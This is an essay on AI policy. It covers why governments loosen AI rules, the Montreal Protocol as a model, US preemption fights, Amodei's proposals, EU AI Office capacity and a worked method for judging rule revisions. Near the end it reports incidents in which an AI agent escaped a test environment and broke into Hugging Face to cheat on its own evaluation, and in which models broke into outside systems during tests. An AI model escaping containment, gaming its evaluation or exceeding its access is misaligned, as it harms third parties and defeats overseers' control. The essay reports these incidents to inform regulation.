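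The evidence on small companies is also of little use for judging rules for the largest AI developers. SB 53's main duties don't apply to small companies, and writing a safety framework costs a large developer very little. Having to delay a model while a rival releases one could cost it a great deal. The competitiveness argument for loosening frontier rules therefore depends on the cost of delay, so studies of paperwork cannot settle it.

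### Why each government may loosen

Two governments may each choose loose rules even if both would prefer that both had strict ones. Suppose that when either country adopts strict rules, both countries gain 3, because a stolen model or an AI-assisted attack can harm people anywhere. Strict rules cost the country that adopts them 2, and if only one country is strict, it also loses business worth 2 to the other. If both are strict, each gains 4, and if both are loose, each gets 0. If only one is strict, it loses 1 and the other gains 5. Each country therefore does better with loose rules, whatever the other chooses.

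| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| A is loose | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If country B is strict, country A gets 5 by loosening its rules and 4 by staying strict. If B is loose, A gets 0 by loosening and −1 by staying strict. A does better with loose rules either way, and so does B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competition for business creates it here. If businesses didn't move, a strict A would get 4 against a strict B and 1 against a loose one, while a loose A would get 3 and 0, so each government would choose strict rules whatever the other did.

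Regulators in Europe and Britain delayed the Basel bank rules largely because of competitive pressure, as they waited to see what the United States would do. AI companies face similar pressure, and the clauses about rivals in their safety frameworks are attempts to deal with it.

Rules that bind every seller in a market reduce the business that a strict country loses. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American developer has no regulatory advantage over a European one there. If this cut the movement of business from 2 to 0.5, A would get 4 or 0.5 by being strict and 3.5 or 0 by being loose, depending on the other country's choice, so A would regulate even if it had to do so alone. But European companies still compete with less regulated rivals in other markets, and a company can decline to sell. In 2024 Meta withheld some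 of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A market rule also doesn't cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally and outside that market.

Reciprocity works because each government's choice now affects what the other does later. If each government will loosen its rules permanently once the other does, the one that loosens first gains 1 in the first year and loses 4 every year after. This deters cheating only if the other side can detect it and later years still matter. Some people in AI policy expect the first country to build far more capable systems to gain a lead that nobody can reverse. A government that believes this has little reason to fear retaliation.

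If strict countries impose trade penalties worth 2 on a loose one, its payoff from loosening against a strict partner falls from 5 to 3, below the 4 it gets by staying strict. But a strict country still gets −1 if everyone else is loose. Everyone being strict and everyone being loose are now both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether enough countries adopt strict rules together.

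Governments can also use trade measures to punish other countries for strict rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

The game assumes that both governments value strict rules. If a government values them at 0.5 instead of 3, it ends up worse off even when both are strict, so it has no interest in a treaty. Much of the disagreement between Brussels and Washington may come from valuing the rules differently. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a government that hears mainly from companies will act as if the rules were worth less than they are.

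### How the Montreal Protocol removed the gain from staying out

In 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Three of the protocol's provisions have kept it current and strict.

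1. Under Article 6, the parties must reassess the controls at least every four years. Beforehand they convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs.
2. Under Article 2, the parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by "adjustment". They try for consensus, and if that fails a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
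3. Under Article 4, parties may not buy the chemicals from outsiders or sell to them, and they later had to stop importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators. An outsider that can show it meets the limits is exempt.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used adjustments quickly. In 1990 they went from requiring a 50% cut in CFCs to requiring a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that deadline up to 1996 for developed countries. If adjustments had required ratification, each of these steps would have waited for dozens of legislatures.

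The Montreal Protocol's trade limits reduced what a country gained by staying out. An outsider could have attracted CFC factories and sold their output to everyone else, but with its main customers inside the treaty it would have had few buyers. South Korea, a large exporter of goods that relied on the chemicals, joined in 1992 partly for this reason. The treaty took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade limits covered most of the market from the start. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their costs of switching. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The parties have ended about 99% of the use of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

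The treaty also sets only a minimum. Article 2 lets any party adopt stricter limits.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States had an unusually easy decision on protecting the ozone layer. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times the cost, and that the cuts would be worth making even if no other country joined. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and governments disagree about whether the benefits of strict rules exceed the costs.

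Chemical companies could also sell the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, and a ban created a market for its new products. AI developers have no equivalent product to sell. They can win customers with a safer model, but they don't earn anything by delaying a release.

Violations of the ban on CFCs can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. No instrument detects an AI training run in this way. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector outside one cannot tell what its chips are computing or what safeguards the developer applied.

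Trade limits are harder to enforce on software than on physical goods, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The nearest equivalent to a restricted good would be advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States already restricts chip sales to China to hold back a rival, but this gives China no reason to adopt safety rules, because doing so would not restore its access. Offering access in return for verified safeguards would copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-member countries that comply. It would also strengthen a military competitor, so few people in Washington would consider it.

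CFCs gave no country a decisive military advantage, so joining the Montreal Protocol early risked some lost sales at most. Its four-year gap between assessments suited atmospheric chemistry, but an AI treaty would need panels that report at least yearly. The protocol's adjustment procedure carries over best because it doesn't depend on a particular technology. An AI treaty could let its members tighten an agreed test or threshold by a large majority vote but require ratification to loosen it.

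### American attempts to override state AI laws

The same competition exists within the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI safety law and states have passed their own. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want federal law to override (preempt) state rules, arguing that fifty different regimes would slow American companies down.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a run of setbacks for that campaign. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked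 Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the standard would have let states keep general laws on fraud, consumers and children, but barred them from regulating how companies develop AI.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has objected to each federal move on that ground. But pressure can work without legal authority. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in sensitive decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law.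 On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have been only one of several causes of the change, since Colorado had already struggled with the original law.

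Congress came closer to a deal over the summer. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency duties and outside audits. Their narrower bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

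In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that converts the bill's clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She has not released the full text. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must also survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party has alone. Either side can therefore block the other, and state laws remain in force while they do. The elections made state regulation the likely default instead of federal override, so the industry now has more reason to bargain.

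The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress rarely preempts state law without replacing it with a federal rule. Past deals of this kind have tended to come when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal rule, and before the state rules become entrenched.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

A federal minimum, or floor, lets states add to it, while a federal maximum, or ceiling, replaces state rules on the same subject.

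The case for a federal ceiling on state AI rules starts with the volume of state legislation. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for people in other states, who did not elect its legislature. CCIA also estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That figure deserves little weight because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on the group's own assumptions.

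A better argument for federal action is that it could be more competent than state regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the June draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois requires outside audits, but the developer pays the auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, revoke licences and set minimum requirements. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, whereas xAI complies with California's law despite having only a cursory framework.

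He gives an example of what happens without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls, which Congress had not designed for this purpose, to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and there was no established procedure for contesting the decision.

Bullock still concluded that the draft's preemption made it worse than nothing. No existing statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and he expected courts to read it more broadly than the sponsors might intend. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules and leaves other state rules in place.

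Any state can add to a federal minimum that is too weak, but only Congress can fix a federal maximum that is too weak, which Romano's examples suggest could take a decade or more. Policy drift makes the delay more harmful as models improve. A three-year limit on preemption helps because the states regain their powers unless Congress votes again, though models can change a great deal in that time. A rule that is too strict is equally hard to remove under either design.

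State rules for frontier AI differ less than one might expect from the number of bills. California, New York and Illinois have substantially identical transparency rules, according to Bullock, and the federal draft copied some of California's almost word for word. The ten-year moratorium would have prevented states from supplying that tested text. For the few developers these laws cover, complying with three similar statutes is a small expense.

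A floor needs someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective", and a different test or deadline may protect more in one respect and less in another. The Clean Air Act has a workable way to decide. It generally lets only the federal government set emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for a waiver to set its own. California decides whether its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and the federal agency can reject that finding only if it is arbitrary. Other states may copy California's standards but not write new ones, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement is still vulnerable. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump used the Congressional Review Act to cancel several California waivers.

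For frontier AI, a federal floor that states can exceed is better than a ceiling, except on the format of paperwork. Differences in format cost money and protect nobody, so federal law could set a single format for incident reports and safety frameworks and require states to accept it. If a deal requires a ceiling on state duties, it should cover only subjects on which a federal duty is in force, and it should lapse when that duty does.

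### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei also wants federal minimum standards. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down, and in November he outlined legislation. *AI*, a summary by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), describes how the legislation would work.

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, without waiting for its release.
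- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. An agency could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined legal process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already observes a 14-day version.
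- An agency would stop models that reach a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, because it rewards companies for making models safer.

A waiting period puts a company at a disadvantage if it adopts one alone, but much less so if every rival must wait too. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves. An antitrust suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. A statute could require the wait without private agreements, though only for companies within its reach.

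David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Some people who favour strict rules share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls it foolish to say AI needs no regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

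The charge that these proposals protect leading companies from competition fits some better than others. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can catch up in the meantime. Floor preemption would let states impose stricter laws on Anthropic, and Amodei also says that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competition would not usually request either. The power to block training carries more risk of protecting established companies, because a newcomer would need the same approval but have fewer lawyers and no history with the agency. An antitrust waiver could let the leading companies agree on more than safety. The export controls Amodei supports would limit Chinese competitors, whatever their merits for security.

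For these reasons, the rules should have the agency write its own tests, exempt small developers until their models reach a named capability, and require companies to publish a record of any talks that a waiver protects. Capture theory also applies to the administration's preferred alternative, a single light national standard, because the companies that CCIA represents would gain from it.

The EU already requires part of what Amodei describes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that since August 2025 the AI Act has made providers of the most capable models test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act has no waiting period, and its rules apply to models on the EU market, so they would not cover a system that a company used only to build its successor. OpenAI's leaders published an essay within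 hours of Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but they proposed no government role and no enforcement, so each company could stop observing the limits if its rivals did not observe them.

### Talks with China and Canada's proposed board

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

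A channel for governments to share reports of AI incidents can help because reciprocity depends on each side knowing what the other has done. Governments that share reports on small failures may also learn whether to trust each other's reports on large ones. But the channel does not change what either government gains by loosening its rules, and because each side chooses what to send, it offers no check on a government that hides incidents.

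Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have proposed a permanent Technology Stability Board. On 3 December Solomon said that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In September Canada and 19 other countries had called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The EU has renewed its own push for a global pact since the American elections. Campaigners and researchers have asked European leaders to support the Canadian board (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

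The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. It tracks risks, coordinates national regulators and reviews whether members keep their promises, but it has no legal power over them. An AI version would resemble the Montreal Protocol's expert panels without the trade limits. The Basel Committee's experience with peer review suggests that large members would ignore its criticism when it suited them.

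Members could strengthen such a board by agreeing to admit to their markets only frontier models whose developers let its inspectors check their safeguards. The rule could take effect once members representing, say, half of the world's spending on AI had joined. American developers would then have to comply to sell in those countries, even if their government stayed out. Trump's tariff threat of August 2025 suggests how Washington might respond, so countries would be safer adopting the rule together than one at a time.

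## Checking whether a proposed revision keeps the protection

Competition between countries and companies will keep producing proposals to loosen AI rules, and some will be sound. An official, a legislator or a critic can judge each proposal in five steps.

1. Fix the baseline. Write down the harm that lawmakers wanted to prevent and everything the rule requires, including duties that have not started yet.
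2. Compare the old and new texts on the five parts of protection: coverage, duties, timing, enforcement and evidence.
3. Estimate the effect over several years in units that anyone can count, such as models covered or audits completed. Decide beforehand how large a loss would be unacceptable, as American bank regulators once proposed to do for Basel II.
4. Ask what evidence prompted the proposal, and check which of its changes that evidence supports.
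5. Decide on conditions. Accept the change, reject it, or accept it together with a new duty that makes up for what it removes.

A reviewer chooses the baseline first, because a bad one can hide a loss of protection. If the baseline includes only duties already in force, a sponsor can truthfully claim that postponing a future duty takes nothing away. If a legislature amends a law four times and compares each version only with the one before, each small cut can look harmless. The safest baseline is the original law with its original dates. The original may contain mistakes, but the reviewer can list those separately without lowering the baseline.

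### A bill with four changes

Suppose a country's AI law is about to take effect. It covers 12 models, and their developers must have each one audited every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. A legislator introduces a bill that would raise the threshold so that the law covers only five models, require audits every two years, allow 30 days for reports and delay the start by 16 months. The sponsor's reason is that the country has so few qualified auditors that they can complete only six audits a year.

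| Part | Law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 12 models | 5 models |
| Duties | Audit every year | Audit every two years |
| Timing | Starts now | Starts in month 16 |
| Enforcement | Same powers and staff | Same powers and staff |
| Evidence | Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 30 days |

Whether a revision keeps the protection also depends on which models lawmakers meant to cover. Suppose the threshold covered five models when lawmakers chose it, and growth in computing power has since brought in seven more. The sponsor could describe a bill that drops those seven as a return to the original number. That would be recalibration if lawmakers meant to cover only the few leading developers. But if they meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the seven newer models may well have it, and dropping them would then be a rollback.

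Over four years, the law would require 48 audits, because each of the 12 models would be audited in months 12, 24, 36 and 48. Under the bill, the duty starts in month 16 and the first audit is due two years later, in month 40. The next is due in month 64, after the four years end. Five models would therefore have one audit each, so the bill removes 43 of the 48 audits, or about 90%.

| Change | Audits lost if the bill made only this change | Audits regained if the bill dropped only this change | Average share of the 43 lost |
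|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 28 | 7 | 16⅓ (38%) |
| Audits every two years | 24 | 5 | 13⅓ (31%) |
| 16-month delay | 24 | 5 | 13⅓ (31%) |
| Reports within 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses from the separate changes add up to 76, more than the 48 audits that the law requires, because the changes overlap. An audit that disappears because the bill no longer covers the model cannot disappear again because of the delay. A fair way to divide the 43 is to apply the three changes that remove audits in each of their six possible orders, count how many additional audits each change removes, and average the counts for each change. Economists call this average a Shapley value. For the threshold, the six counts are 28, 28, 14, 14, 7 and 7, which average 16⅓.

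The number of audits restored matters most in negotiations. A sponsor who drops the delay appears to restore 24 audits but restores only 5 if the other changes stay.

These figures depend on assumptions that a reviewer should state. If the first audit fell due on the day the duty starts, the law would still produce 48 audits but the bill would produce 10, so adding that due date to the bill would gain as many audits as removing the delay. The loss from the delay is temporary, while the other two changes cut audits from 12 a year to an average of 2.5 for as long as the law lasts. The figures also assume a constant number of models, but more will cross either threshold as training compute grows, so a real estimate needs a projection for each threshold.

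Incident reports need a separate count. If each model has one reportable incident every two years, the regulator would receive 24 reports in four years under the law and about 7 under the bill, because the bill would cover five models for 32 months. The longer deadline would not reduce the number of reports, but if several models share a flaw, it might delay the regulator's warning to their developers by 15 days.

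### Which changes the evidence supports

The shortage of auditors is a serious reason to require fewer audits. Auditors can complete only six a year, or 24 in four years, so they could never have done the 48 the law required. The bill therefore removes 19 audits that could have been done, and a critic who mentions only the cut of 43 required audits invites an easy rebuttal. But the bill would use only 5 of the 24 audits available, and a shortage of auditors doesn't affect how quickly a company can report an incident.

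| Change | Duty that could make up for it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The seven dropped models stay under the reporting duty, and the regulator picks one of them at random for an audit each year | Keep, with this condition |
| Reports within 30 days | A short notice within 72 hours, then the full report | Keep, with this condition |
| Audits every two years | An extra audit before each major new version | Saves little if developers release a major version every year |
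| 16-month delay | Incident reports from the original date, and a first audit on the new start date | Makes up only part of the loss; reject |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents but 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

If legislators accepted the first two changes on these conditions and rejected the others, auditors would examine the five largest models every year, plus one of the remaining seven chosen at random. That is 24 audits over four years, the most the country can do. Each of the seven would have a 46% chance of being audited at least once in those years, so its developer would have some reason to stay prepared. The regulator would also receive incident reports on all 12 models from the start. A small developer could fairly complain about paying for an audit that its rivals escaped by luck, so the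 state should pay for the random audits.

### Warning signs in the record

A full test takes time that critics often lack. Five warning signs are quicker to check, because each appears in public documents.

| Sign | Where it shows | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact assessment | The documents published with the proposal | The EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act | A real deadline was close |
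| Repeated delay | The start date in each successive version | The EU's due diligence duties moved from 2027 to 2028, then to 2029 | Essential guidance was late |
| Exemptions that grow | The number of companies covered, counted from the original law | The AI Act's concessions for small companies now reach firms with up to 749 employees | The rule burdened harmless companies |
| Results become efforts | Verbs, as when "ensure" gives way to "support" | The AI Act's duty on staff AI literacy | No company could guarantee the result |
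| Enforcement without staff | Budgets, filled posts, and the number of inspections | EU governments that were late in naming their AI authorities | A new agency is still hiring |

A change from requiring a result to requiring only an effort is easy to miss because the subject of the duty stays the same. It also weakens enforcement, as with AI literacy, even if the regulator keeps the same powers.

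A reviewer should treat a second delay as a rollback if it cites the same unfinished task as the first and nobody has faced consequences for not finishing it. Any of these signs is a good reason to run the full test, but none of them proves a rollback, because innocent explanations are common.

### Whether the regulator can do the work

Enforcement can weaken without any change to a rule's text, so a reviewer has to look at the regulator too. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for evaluation, order measures to reduce risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

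The EU AI Office had 145 staff in late July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, so even by that old count the office has about one safety specialist per model. The office is also short of money. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot penalise anyone, began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the position in 2025.

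Fortune (2026) described the office as already expanding by 38 people, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depend on the 2027 budget. The Commission also thought the office would need 38 new staff for its extra tasks under the 2026 amendment. If these are the same 38 posts, they may do little for the supervision of frontier models.

The office also needs procedural rules before it can use all its powers. The rules for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The equivalent rules for AI systems, which the office supervises under the 2026 amendment, were still a draft on 19 November, when the institute commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement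 Proceedings* (2026).

Even with a small staff, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. But asking questions takes much less work than checking the answers. In November, three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

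Staff shortages can also justify a revision that covers fewer models. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI, in an argument similar to Soares's, said that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. But *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned the Commission against spending its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, at the expense of fundamental rights. A reviewer should ask how many staff the regulator has for each covered model before and after a revision, and which work it would stop doing.

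### Incident reports as evidence for revision

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did this to cheat on its own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

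Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' reports alerted the Commission, but it needed legal powers to demand the rest and needs staff to assess the replies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was still assessing them on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

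The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a company may not have to report an escape that an engineer stops before it causes harm.

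The five steps also apply to revisions that tighten a rule. For example, a revision could require developers of systemic-risk models to report any escape from a test environment, harmful or not. This would widen coverage and provide more evidence, and it responds to specific incidents. The main drawback is that companies and officials would spend time on trivial cases, so the duty should cover only unauthorised access to outside systems and attempts to get it. University researchers who train small models would stay exempt.

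One well-documented incident can show how a failure happens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief in which 40 experts convened by the United Nations concluded that, in the Hugging Face breach, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. To estimate how often such failures happen, a regulator needs the number of incidents and the amount of use that produced them. If reports double while companies run ten times as many agents, the number of reports per agent has fallen by 80%. Incident forms should therefore record how many hours the developer's agents ran during the reporting period. Reports can also increase because companies get better at noticing incidents.

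Companies also have reason to fear reporting, since the Commission is preparing investigations of two companies that disclosed their own incidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. An AI law could offer similar terms for prompt reports of near misses. A company might then report a reckless practice early to avoid a fine, so the protection should lapse if the same failure happens again.

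### What the procedure cannot settle

Counting audits does not measure their quality, and five thorough audits may protect people better than 24 superficial ones. There is also no standard way to weigh one part of protection against another. If a bill widens coverage but delays the start, a reviewer can describe both effects precisely but must still judge which matters more.

The hardest question is how to value a harm that has never happened. Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the harm's probability. Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to American agencies, has recommended it since 2003 for benefits that nobody can quantify. Suppose an audit costs €1 million and the accident it is meant to prevent would cost €20 billion. The alternative to the invented bill provides 19 more audits than the bill, at a cost of €19 million. The extra audits pay for themselves if they reduce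 the chance of the accident over four years by just under one in a thousand, or just under one in a hundred if the accident would cost €2 billion.

Legislators can discuss whether a one-in-a-thousand reduction is plausible more easily than an unlimited danger. But no data can show whether the audits would achieve it. The method also fails for the worst harms. If millions of people could die, the required reduction becomes so small that nearly any safety rule passes, including rules that do almost nothing.

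A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in a number of independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Under the invented law, the regulator would watch 12 models for four years, or 48 model-years. If no disaster happened in that time, the rate could still be as high as about 6% per model per year, judging by the record alone. Under the bill, the regulator would watch five models for 32 months, or about 13 model-years, and after a clean record the rate could still be more than 20%.

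Few people think the true rate is anywhere near that high, but they base this on reasoning about the models and their safeguards, because the record is too short to support it. New models also differ from old ones, so past years are weaker evidence than independent trials would be. The UN's experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. If legislators passed the bill because nothing had gone wrong, their successors would have even less evidence for the next revision.
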